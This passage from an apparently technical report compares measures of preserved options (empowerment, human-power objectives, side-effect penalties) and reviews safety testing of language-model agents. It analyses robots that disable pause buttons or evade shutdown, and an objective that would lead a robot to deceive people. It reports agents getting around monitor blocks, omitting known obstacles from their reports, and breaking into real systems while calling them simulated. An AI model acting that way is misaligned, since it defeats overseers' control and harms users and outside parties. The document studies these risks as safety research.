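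### Other people's abilities

Every attainable value in the formula belongs to the agent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about both attainable utility preservation and the future-task method. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) contrasts the agent's options with a supervisor's ability to intervene.

Suppose a robot moves the vase into a cupboard that only it can open, so that it needs three steps to reach the vase instead of two. With γ at 0.996, the attainable value of fetching the vase falls from 0.992 to 0.988, so the penalty is tiny, even though nobody else can use the vase. If the robot instead gives the only key to the vase's owner, it loses access and incurs the full penalty, even though the owner is better off. In the Damage gridworld, the method did protect a person, but only because bumping into them changed which states the robot could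 reach.

Turner answered in a forum discussion that corrigibility fills the gap. If an agent keeps its own options open and freely lets people direct it, then its options are in effect theirs. That may be enough for an operator who can tell the robot to open the cupboard, but it is little use to a visitor whom the robot does not obey. Even for the operator, this answer assumes more than the experiments tested, since a robot that leaves its off switch alone may still ignore an instruction to hand over the key.

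## Preserving people's options instead of the agent's

Designers could measure the options of the people around the robot instead of the robot's own. The designers would then need a way to measure what people can do without knowing what those people want.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a general-purpose goal to replace the ones that designers write for each new machine. They noticed that many specific goals amount to having more options. Players of the board game Othello improved once they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them, and money likewise gives its owner more opportunities. But counting actions is not enough, because several actions may have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined **empowerment** as the most information that an agent's actions could send to its own sensors:

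𝔈 = max_{p(a)} I(A; S).

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the sensors register afterward, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits learned about A by seeing S. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. If each action sequence always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Someone who can press one of four buttons, two that open a door and two that shut it, has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button does the opposite one time in ten, they have 0.53 bits.

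An AI that maximized its own empowerment would seek power by design. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) instead had an assistant raise a person's empowerment. In one test, a simulated person was trapped in the middle of a grid by four heavy blocks that the assistant could move. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from their movements always succeeded if it had only two candidate goals and one was correct. If the correct goal was missing, it succeeded 55 percent of the time. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, though the person took 4.8 steps on average instead of about 2.6.

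Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An assistant shared the controls but could not see the flags. The researchers added a rough substitute for empowerment to the assistant's reward by measuring the spread of positions that random use of the controls would lead to. This raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 percent. When they gave the substitute too much weight, the assistant hovered and prevented the player from landing. A craft on the ground has few positions left to reach, so a measure of open options can fall when the player succeeds.

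Empowerment also includes influence over things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a person with four possible goals and three moves. A robot can block all four goals and let the person play with seven useless switches. At each move they can flip one switch or none, which gives 8³, or 512, possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let the person go straight to any goal. They can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or reach none, which gives 13 histories and only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would block the goals and give them the switches.

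### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham define power by which goals people can attain. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. For example, "flowers in the vase" includes every state in which the vase holds flowers, wherever the robot is. Every state must belong to at least one goal. The robot has a model of how a person would act given a particular goal, including their mistakes.

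A person's **capability** C_g(s) measures how well they could attain goal g from state s. Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, capability depends only on how likely each course of events is. It is 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, 1 once the person has attained it, and less than 1 before then. Until the goal is attained or the game ends, capability depends only on its possible values at the next step and their probabilities, and it rises with those values. An independence axiom adds that if two prospects share a possible result, that result does not affect which prospect is better. The standard theorem behind expected utility then implies that capability equals F(𝔼[f(C_g(s′))]) for some increasing functions f and F, where s′ is the next state.

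The axioms do not determine f and F any further. Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest pair for convenience, which gives

C_g(s) = γ 𝔼[C_g(s′)],

with C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g, and 0 if the game has ended without the person attaining g. Capability is therefore the discounted probability that the person attains the goal if they try. It resembles reachability, except that it uses what the person would actually do instead of the best available policy.

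A person's **individual power** adds up their capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ.

Here the axioms determine everything except the exponent ζ and the unit.

| Axiom | Requirement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality, continuity and independence | All goals count alike, more capability means more power, and goals with equal capability in two states don't affect how the states compare | Power is F(Σ f(C_g)) for increasing F and f |
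| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person can't reach changes nothing | f(0) = 0, and F and f don't depend on the number of goals |
| Reliability | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | f curves upward |
| Delay | Multiplying every capability by the same factor doesn't change how states compare | f is a power of C_g, with an exponent above 1 |
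| Composition | Power in two unrelated situations adds up | F is a logarithm |

The delay axiom alone would also allow negative powers and logarithms of C_g, but these are undefined when C_g is 0. The composition axiom leads to the outer logarithm because the capability for two unrelated goals together is the product of the separate capabilities. For example, someone who can attain any of four goals at home and any of eight at work can attain 32 combinations, so their power is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

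The exponent ζ determines how much reliability counts. A diner who can order steak or chicken and be sure of getting it has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Suppose another diner must choose between two coin tosses, one between steak and chicken and the other between fish and salad. This diner can get any one of the four dishes with probability 1/2. At ζ = 1 the sum is 4 × 1/2 = 2, so this diner also has 1 bit, which equals their empowerment. At ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so they have 0 bits, the same as someone who will get steak whatever they do.

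The reliability axiom rules out ζ = 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. A person who can secure any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever the person does, they have (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which equals −log₂ k when ζ = 2. The symmetry is elegant, but it isn't evidence that people value reliability to that degree.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that someone who can reliably attain many different goals also has high empowerment, if no course of events satisfies two goals at once. But as the useless switches show, someone can have high empowerment without being able to reliably attain many goals. Even in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a goal, so that no influence was useless, the two measures often ranked states differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

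Neutrality raises the same problem as Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom, which makes all menus with a single option equally good. If the goals include having the vase face each of ten directions, being able to turn the vase gives a person 3.3 bits, while being able to choose whether to see a doctor gives 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can divide some matters more finely than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. They suggest treating every state as a goal, but the measure would then depend on how finely the robot describes the world, as relative reachability does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system with such an objective can also game the choice of goals.

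### When a longer menu means less power

For a person who always chooses well, the sum inside the logarithm has the form of Kreps's formula. Each goal plays the role of a taste, and a menu's value under that taste is the highest probability of attaining the goal, raised to the power ζ. The sum rises whenever one capability rises and none falls, as Kreps's ordinal theorem requires. Adding an option cannot lower any capability, so monotonicity holds.

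But Heitzig and Potham allow for human mistakes. Suppose a diner is five times as likely to pick the dish they want as each other dish. With k dishes on the menu, they pick it with probability 5/(k + 4). With ζ = 2, the menus compare as follows.

| Dishes on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.35 |
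| 16 | 25% | 0 |
| 40 | 11% | −0.95 |

Four dishes are best, and sixteen are no better than one. Adding a dish can lower the measure, even though the measure still increases in every capability, because each new dish makes the others harder to pick correctly. In general, if the person is b times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, the best number of options is (b − 1)/(ζ − 1).

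A robot that follows this rule will not overwhelm people with choices, which Heitzig and Potham count as an advantage over maximizing empowerment. But the result depends on how competent the robot thinks people are. If it thought the diner was only twice as likely to pick the right dish as any other dish, the best menu would have one dish. A robot that underestimated people would therefore have a reason to take choices away from them, and they might never get the chance to show it was wrong.

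### Bystanders

Raising one person's power can lower somebody else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal, which reappeared elsewhere when reached. The researchers trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander.

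Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence on the state three steps later than they would have with an assistant that acted at random. This measure differs from counting reachable states. If an assistant wheels a visitor from room to room on its own schedule, the visitor can still end up in any room but no longer decides which.

The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

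| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could not pull boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistants assumed that the bystander would move at random when they calculated the user's empowerment, so they had less to gain from freezing anyone.

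These percentages combine harm with failure to help, because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, even though an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander equally trapped. Freezing a bystander is plainly harm, however, and the choice of objective made the most difference when the assistant could freeze the bystander.

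An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each person.

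### Adding up power over people and time

A plain sum also treats 4 bits for the user and none for the bystander as equal to 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone affected in a way that favors the people with least:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where I_h is the power of person h and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the robot dislikes inequality. At ξ = 1, the equal split scores 1 and the unequal one scores about −0.09.

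The derivation resembles the one for individual power. Treating people alike and comparing states only by the people whose power differs leads to a sum of transformed powers. Another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, so the transformed value must approach zero as power grows. Delaying everybody's goals equally subtracts the same number of bits from each person's power. This must not change the ranking of states, which leaves only linear and exponential functions. Inequality aversion then selects the negative exponential, the only one for which shifting a bit from a stronger person to a weaker one always helps. The outer logarithm again comes from an axiom about adding up unrelated situations, but here the axiom applies only when there is one person.

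The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice between two options. At ξ = 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any possible gain to one other person who also had 1 bit. At ξ = 3, it outweighs any possible combined gain to as many as seven such people.

It also gives the robot a reason to redistribute power. Suppose one person can attain 32 goals (5 bits) and another can attain 2 (1 bit). At ξ = 1, the robot would prefer to reduce the first person to 8 goals if that raised the second to 4, even though the first would lose 24 goals and the second would gain 2. The objective gives the robot no separate reason to ask either person whether the transfer is fair.

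The last step is to combine P over time and over chance:

L(s_t) = −log₂ 𝔼[(Σ_{u ≥ t} γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ].

The discount factor γ_r comes from two axioms: putting the same first moment in front of two histories doesn't change which is better, and having more power sooner is better than having it later. The delay axiom again allows linear functions and exponentials of either sign. Heitzig and Potham choose positive η and ρ because they want the robot to avoid uneven power over time and uncertainty about the future, so the signs are value judgments rather than consequences of the axioms. With ρ = 1, the robot can calculate L one step at a time. It then picks actions at random, favoring those with higher scores, because the measure will probably miss some things that matter.

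### What the robot would do

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* tests an earlier form of this objective in a small grid with one human behind a locked door. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can lead a robot to help without a stated task, but the grid had no second person and no off switch. Heitzig and Potham leave larger tests to a companion paper, so the rest of their predictions come from small mathematical models or informal argument.

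One prediction is that the robot will ask before it does something irreversible. Suppose a person wants one of two actions, gives the wrong order one time in ten, and loses 1 percent of the goal's value with every round of delay. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's capability is 0.891. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964, while asking twice raises it only to 0.958, so the robot asks once. The 2025 paper reported two requests for the same error rate. The robot eventually obeys because otherwise the person could not attain the goal.

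In the off-switch game, the robot defers less as it learns what the human wants. This robot never learns which goal a person has, so it does not lose its reason to ask in that way. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could also weight the possible goals by what it observes, which would make it a better assistant. That might bring back the problem, because a robot that was sure of a person's goal would give little weight to their ability to choose another.

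The robot also has a reason to make binding commitments. Its buttons add little to the person's power if the person doesn't know what they do. By labeling the buttons and committing to act as labeled, the robot gives up some of its own options but makes the person's options more useful. Heitzig and Potham prove that when a perfectly rational person is uncertain what the robot will do, the robot never loses by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway.

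But the objective depends on what people can attain, and sometimes they can attain more if they have false beliefs about each other. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each will drain it if they expect the other to. The robot could tell each that the other is saving water. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to manipulate beliefs in situations like this. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility forbids such manipulation if the people are the robot's programmers. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing gaps between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. The penalty would counter the incentive to deceive without removing it.

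The robot may also gain power for itself. If it does research to help people, it may be the only one able to understand and use some of the results. It also has a reason to protect itself, because if it stops working, people lose the power its help gives them.

This is why the robot may refuse to be paused. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit because the person can choose whether to press it, but the person loses 10 bits during each pause. In Heitzig and Potham's calculation, the robot leaves the button working only if it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would then lose its help permanently.

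The calculation probably overstates the robot's tolerance of the pause button. It scores a state in which the person has y bits as −y^(−ξη), but the objective as defined gives −2^(−ξηy). Under that definition, with ξ and η both equal to 1, the robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance of a pause is below about one in a thousand. Ten bits is a large loss on this scale because it divides the effective number of attainable goals by 1,024.

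Either way, the more people depend on the robot, the less it will let them pause it. Heitzig and Potham propose that designers make the robot assume it might break down at any time. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it, so they would also lose less if it were paused. But the robot would still decide whether to allow the pause based on its own estimate of what people would lose.

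## How language-model agents are kept from irreversible actions

Commercial agents built on language models edit code, send email and buy things for people, and many of their mistakes are hard to undo. They often ask before taking an irreversible step, but only because their developers trained them to and gave them written rules about when to ask. Heitzig and Potham's robot would ask because asking raises its measure of human power.

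According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-5.6 models, the company used to give its models extra instructions to be careful with users' data. It then trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data even when they aren't given those instructions. When the models operate a computer, they also follow a **confirmation policy**, written rules about which actions need the user's approval. The policy is in the text the models receive with each job, so OpenAI can change it quickly without retraining them, and outside developers can write their own.

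OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar methods for a stronger model released in September. OpenAI trained Astra on many examples of how the Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behavior, applies to real situations. It also penalized cheating and unauthorized actions during training.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise tentatively credits its newer models' improvement to changes in the situations they train on. Neither account mentions a penalty on lost options or any other explicit term for preserving them. The companies describe their training only in outline, so a deployed agent could still have such a term.

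### Tests of destructive actions

In OpenAI's test for GPT-5.6, the model has to complete a task without overwriting a user's changes, which testers have placed in its way. The first score measures only whether the model leaves the changes alone, so a model could presumably get full marks by doing nothing. The second also requires it to complete the task correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on the first and 0.44 on the second, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.44. Sol fell short of a perfect first score by about 40 percent more than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI describes it as still strong at avoiding overwrites.

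The tests for Astra use realistic workplace software, including email, web browsers and sales tools. OpenAI deliberately made them difficult, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and easily confused files, but every task can be completed safely. The table compares Sol and Astra with and without the confirmation policy.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
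|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so training seems to have made more difference than the written rules. The policy helped Sol most with transactions, which it specifically covers. The zeros for destructive actions are encouraging, but a payment or a leaked secret can be just as hard to take back as a deleted file. Scores also depend heavily on the difficulty of the test, as Sol had scored 0.98 on an earlier, easier test of whether it asked before financial transactions.

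Two other tests come closer to measuring whether an agent accepts correction. In the first, another model has just blocked the agent's action as unsafe and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, usually by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did. In the second, the agent encounters a barrier in its environment, such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

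OpenAI warns that an agent with no failures on such tests may still ignore restrictions in other situations. The 19 percent figure also suggests that Astra's task gives it a reason to get past obstacles, though its training usually outweighs that reason. Neither test includes an attempt to switch the agent off.

OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Users can't decide how to handle an obstacle they haven't been told about.

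### Stopping to ask

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder to free up space. There is a 5 percent chance that the folder contains something the user needs. Losing it would do 100 units of harm, while interrupting the user to ask would do 0.5. Deleting without asking has an expected harm of 5 units, so the agent should ask. But if a test gives the agent 1 point for freeing the space and 0 for an unfinished task, the agent scores higher by deleting the folder without asking.

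Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (*Designing for Doubt*, 2026) call this incentive to go ahead **compliance bias** and argue that it is present in training, testing and the way companies measure their products. They cite research showing that some graders for web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to act and one that leaks a user's credit card.

Their remedy is for the agent to pause when something specific is missing, say what it is, and take a definite step to get it. They distinguish three cases:

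- The agent lacks information. "Give Sarah a bonus" does not specify which Sarah or how much, so the agent should ask.
- The agent can't confirm how things stand, for example whether its last action worked. It should check once and hand the problem to a person if the check doesn't settle it.
- The agent lacks authority, because the user has not approved this particular commitment. It should explain the consequences and ask for approval.

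Whether an agent needs approval depends on the action, not on how uncertain the model is. This avoids a weakness of the off-switch game, where the robot stops deferring to the human once it is confident enough in its plan. Software that requires approval for every large payment will keep requiring it however confident the agent becomes. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are important enough to need approval.

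Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on 144 scenarios with seven families of models, using software that enforced the pauses. In their preliminary results, the software blocked between 87.5 and 91 percent of hazardous actions, but it also interfered with some legitimate work, and usability on authorized tasks was between 75 and 92 percent.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) connects irreversible digital actions with Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. A single keystroke can execute a $500 million trade, and Li argues that systems built to maximize expected value will commit to such actions too early because they undervalue the chance to learn more. A system that ignores what it could learn by waiting will make this mistake, but the planner in the forest road example maximized expected value and still waited. An agent can also wait if it expects a useful answer from its user. The folder example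 goes wrong because the test gives no weight to what the user might lose.

### Damage from mistaken beliefs

An agent can also destroy something by accident. GPT-5.6 sometimes deleted a user's home folder, which holds their personal files, when the user had given it full access to the computer. OpenAI said the model had been trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the real one by mistake. A penalty on lost options would probably not have helped, because an agent calculates the penalty from its own predictions. If it expects to delete an empty temporary folder, the penalty will be close to zero.

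In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the models connected. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 real systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

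In the folder example, suppose the agent thinks the folder is real with probability q and doesn't care about losses in a simulation. Deleting the folder now has an expected loss of 5q, while asking still has a loss of 0.5, so the agent asks only if q is above 0.1. If it is more than 90 percent sure that it is in a simulation, it deletes the folder without asking, even if it cares a great deal about real files.

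Anthropic's first explanation was an honest mistake of this kind. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it reported three of the incidents and said that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind about Mythos 5. When researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

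Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the folder example, an agent set on finishing can reason its way to a low enough q. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. In June it had already reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal workings indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

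An agent can recognize that its target is real and still attack it if it is wrong about what it may do. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model carried it out significantly less often.

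In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. Telling an agent to pause when in doubt is of little use if it has no way to stop.

Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Some of them might have stopped if the systems had been real, but a simulated test can't show this. Better tests may not solve the problem, because models are getting better at recognizing tests. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra had.

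### Learned caution and explicit formulas

Learned caution can avoid relative reachability's counting problem. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people keep and throw away, so it can treat family photographs differently from temporary files without anyone assigning a weight to each. It can also recognize when a loss is the purpose of the task. A penalty on lost states is the same whether a user asked the agent to delete an old draft or the agent deleted it by accident.

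A trained agent can also take other people into account, for example by noticing that a colleague still uses a shared file. The confirmation policy doesn't guarantee this, because it requires the agent to ask its user, who may not know or care what the colleague needs. The companies in Anthropic's incidents had no say in what the agents did.

Designers can work out beforehand what a formula favors, whereas they know an agent's learned caution mainly from how it behaves in tests. At least in a small world, they can calculate how large a penalty will make a robot walk around a vase but still let it make an omelette. A penalty on lost options would also encourage an agent to copy a folder before deleting it, without being told to make backups, because the copy preserves the contents. A rule that every deletion needs approval applies whether or not there is a copy.

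A formula can also penalize losses in a simulation as much as losses in the real world. The agent can't get a deleted record back in either case, so if it penalizes lost states, it has no reason to ask whether the record is real. But the penalty covers only what the agent includes in its model of the world. An agent that accepted Anthropic's instructions and assumed it had no internet access might have omitted the outside companies from its calculation.

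Developers can add a check that doesn't depend on the agent's caution. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch behavior like that in the incidents. Another set of monitors, which review an agent's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Software that blocks every deletion until a person approves it doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't mislead it. This check works whether or not the agent values keeping options open, though the agent may still have a reason to look for a way around it.

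## One example scored by every measure

Unlike software that blocks every deletion until a person approves it, the measures of options in earlier sections compare actions with one another. They can disagree about even a very small example. The example and scores below are original to this report.

A robot is tidying a room. Somebody will later give it one of three tasks: A, put flowers in the vase; B, unroll a carpet, which needs a clear floor; or C, fetch a book from a locked cupboard. The owner has left the only keys on the table and is about to pick them up. The robot can wait, break the vase (sweeping the pieces aside so the floor stays clear), take the keys before the owner does, or break the vase and take the keys. In the table, 1 means the robot, or the owner working alone, could still complete a task, and 0 means they could not. There is no discounting.

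| Action | Robot's values (A, B, C) | Menu value | Penalty on losses | Penalty on all changes | Owner's values (A, B, C) | Owner's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Break the vase | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 bit |
| Take the keys | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 bit |
| Do both | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 bits |

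The menu value is the average of the robot's three values. This is Kreps's formula with a weight of 1/3 on each taste, and it is also POWER, apart from some rescaling. The owner's power is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tasks they can complete.

Both penalties compare an action with waiting. Krakovna and colleagues wrote them as two cases of one formula,

Σᵢ pᵢ f(bᵢ − wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the attainable value of task i after the action, bᵢ is its value in the baseline and pᵢ is its weight. If f(d) is max(d, 0), only losses count. If f(d) is |d|, gains count too. Attainable utility preservation also divides by the total value after waiting, which here multiplies every penalty by 3/2 and leaves their order unchanged.

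### Trading the vase for the keys

Waiting has the same menu value as doing both, so the keys exactly make up for the vase. Suppose the keys lay behind the vase and the robot could reach them in time only by knocking it over. A robot that maximized its menu value would be indifferent between waiting and doing both, and saving a single step would be reason enough to break the vase. It would also break the vase if C had even slightly more weight than A, because doing both would then have the higher menu value. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER likewise depends on the distribution of goals.

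A penalty on any fall in the total would not protect the vase either, because the total does not fall. Krakovna and colleagues made the same objection to penalizing lost empowerment. The robot can complete two tasks after waiting and two after doing both, so its empowerment is 1 bit in each case.

The menu values assume that the robot learns its task in time to choose. If it had to pick a task without knowing which one was wanted, it would succeed one time in three after any of the four actions. Learning the task is therefore worth 1/3 after waiting and 2/3 after taking the keys. It is worth nothing after breaking the vase, because the robot can then only unroll the carpet.

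Now suppose the robot already knows its favorite task, and an observer thinks A, B and C are equally likely to be the favorite. If the robot picks at random among the actions that leave its favorite possible, the observer should assign probability 5/12 to it taking only the keys, 1/4 to waiting, 1/4 to doing both and 1/12 to only breaking the vase. This agrees with Tarsney's results, since taking only the keys leaves the robot with every task that any other action would. Inclusion does not rank waiting against doing both, but swapping the labels A and C turns one menu into the other, so the two actions are equally likely.

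Under the penalty on losses, taking the keys can't offset breaking the vase, but the robot isn't penalized for taking the keys. The penalty on all changes is the same for taking the keys as for breaking the vase, and it ranks the four actions in the same order as the owner's power does.

That agreement depends on the owner having only one set of keys, so the robot can gain access to the cupboard only if the owner loses it. If the robot copied the keys and put the originals back, the penalty on all changes would still be 1/3, although the owner would have lost nothing. If it dropped the keys down a drain, the owner's power would fall to 1 bit, but both penalties would be 0 because the robot could not have opened the cupboard anyway. If the robot took the keys but always opened the cupboard when asked, the owner could still get the book, so their power would stay at 1.58 bits.

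Distance can also make the robot's loss much smaller than the owner's. Turner, commenting on a forum post by Vika, observed that a vase on the other side of the planet would never affect an agent's attainable values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot 1,000 steps from the vase values task A at about 0.00004. If it broke the vase by remote control, its penalty would be about 0.00001, while an owner standing next to the vase would lose all use of it.

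### Adding a shutdown

Suppose instead that the owner is about to switch the robot off for good. If the robot waits, it will be off and its values will be (0, 0, 0). If it hides, it will stay on and keep its current values of (1, 1, 0).

| Measure | Wait for shutdown | Evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Menu value | 0 | 2/3 |
| Penalty on losses, compared with waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on all changes, compared with waiting | 0 | 2/3 |
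| Either penalty, compared with the starting state | 2/3 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes its menu value hides. The penalty on losses has no effect, so the robot hides if it would earn any reward by staying on. The penalty on all changes makes the robot accept shutdown if the penalty times its designer-chosen weight exceeds that reward.

Dividing by the scale is impossible here, because the scale is the total value after waiting, which is 0. Turner and colleagues allow designers to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. If the switch fails one time in twenty, waiting leaves values of (0.05, 0.05, 0). The changes from hiding add up to 1.9 and the scale is 0.1, so the divided penalty is 19. If the switch fails half the time, the divided penalty is only 1. The divided penalty therefore discourages hiding more strongly when the switch is more reliable, although dividing was meant only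 to make the units irrelevant.

Comparing with the starting state reverses the result, because shutdown is then the change and hiding prevents it. Turner liked the related idea of comparing with the current state, but warned in the same forum discussion that it would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. Tasks A, B and C do not count the loss of the off switch itself, which is probably why Krakovna and colleagues' agents left their off switches alone even with the starting-state baseline, though Turner and colleagues' agent did not leave its own alone.

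The owner's power depends on what else the owner might want and how much they need the robot. An owner who can do all three tasks alone has 1.58 bits of power whether or not the robot hides. If "have the robot off" counts as a fourth goal, the owner has 2 bits when the robot allows shutdown and still 1.58 when it hides. But if the owner needs the robot's help with two of the tasks, shutdown leaves them able to attain only the third task and having the robot off, which is 1 bit. A robot that hides from the switch but otherwise helps leaves them with 1.58 bits. A robot that maximized the owner's power would then hide, which is consistent with Heitzig and Potham's prediction that their robot would usually prevent its own destruction.

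### Losses only: a menu with capped tastes

The penalty on losses ranks menus consistently with Kreps's axioms whenever the baseline bᵢ for each task i is fixed. Let the menu M be the set of plans open to the robot after an action, and let uᵢ(π) be how well plan π does at task i. The attainable value wᵢ is the maximum of uᵢ(π) over the plans in M. With equal weights omitted, the penalty is the sum of max(bᵢ − wᵢ, 0) over the tasks.

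For each task,

max(bᵢ − wᵢ, 0) = bᵢ − min(wᵢ, bᵢ).

If wᵢ is below the baseline, both sides equal bᵢ − wᵢ, and otherwise both are 0. Adding up the tasks and changing the sign gives

−Σᵢ max(bᵢ − wᵢ, 0) = Σᵢ min(wᵢ, bᵢ) − Σᵢ bᵢ.

The last sum does not depend on what the robot does, so the penalty ranks menus by the sum of min(wᵢ, bᵢ). Krakovna and colleagues used the same identity to connect their future-task method with relative reachability.

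To get from here to Kreps's formula, we move the cap inside the maximum:

min(max_{π ∈ M} uᵢ(π), bᵢ) = max_{π ∈ M} min(uᵢ(π), bᵢ).

This works because capping two numbers at the same level never reverses their order, so the best plan before capping is still among the best afterward. If we define U(π, i) as min(uᵢ(π), bᵢ), the robot ranks menus by

Σᵢ max_{π ∈ M} U(π, i).

This is Kreps's formula, with plans as the options and one taste for each task. Each taste is capped at its baseline level, so the robot gets no credit for being able to do a task better than it could have by default. The ranking therefore satisfies monotonicity and axiom (1.5).

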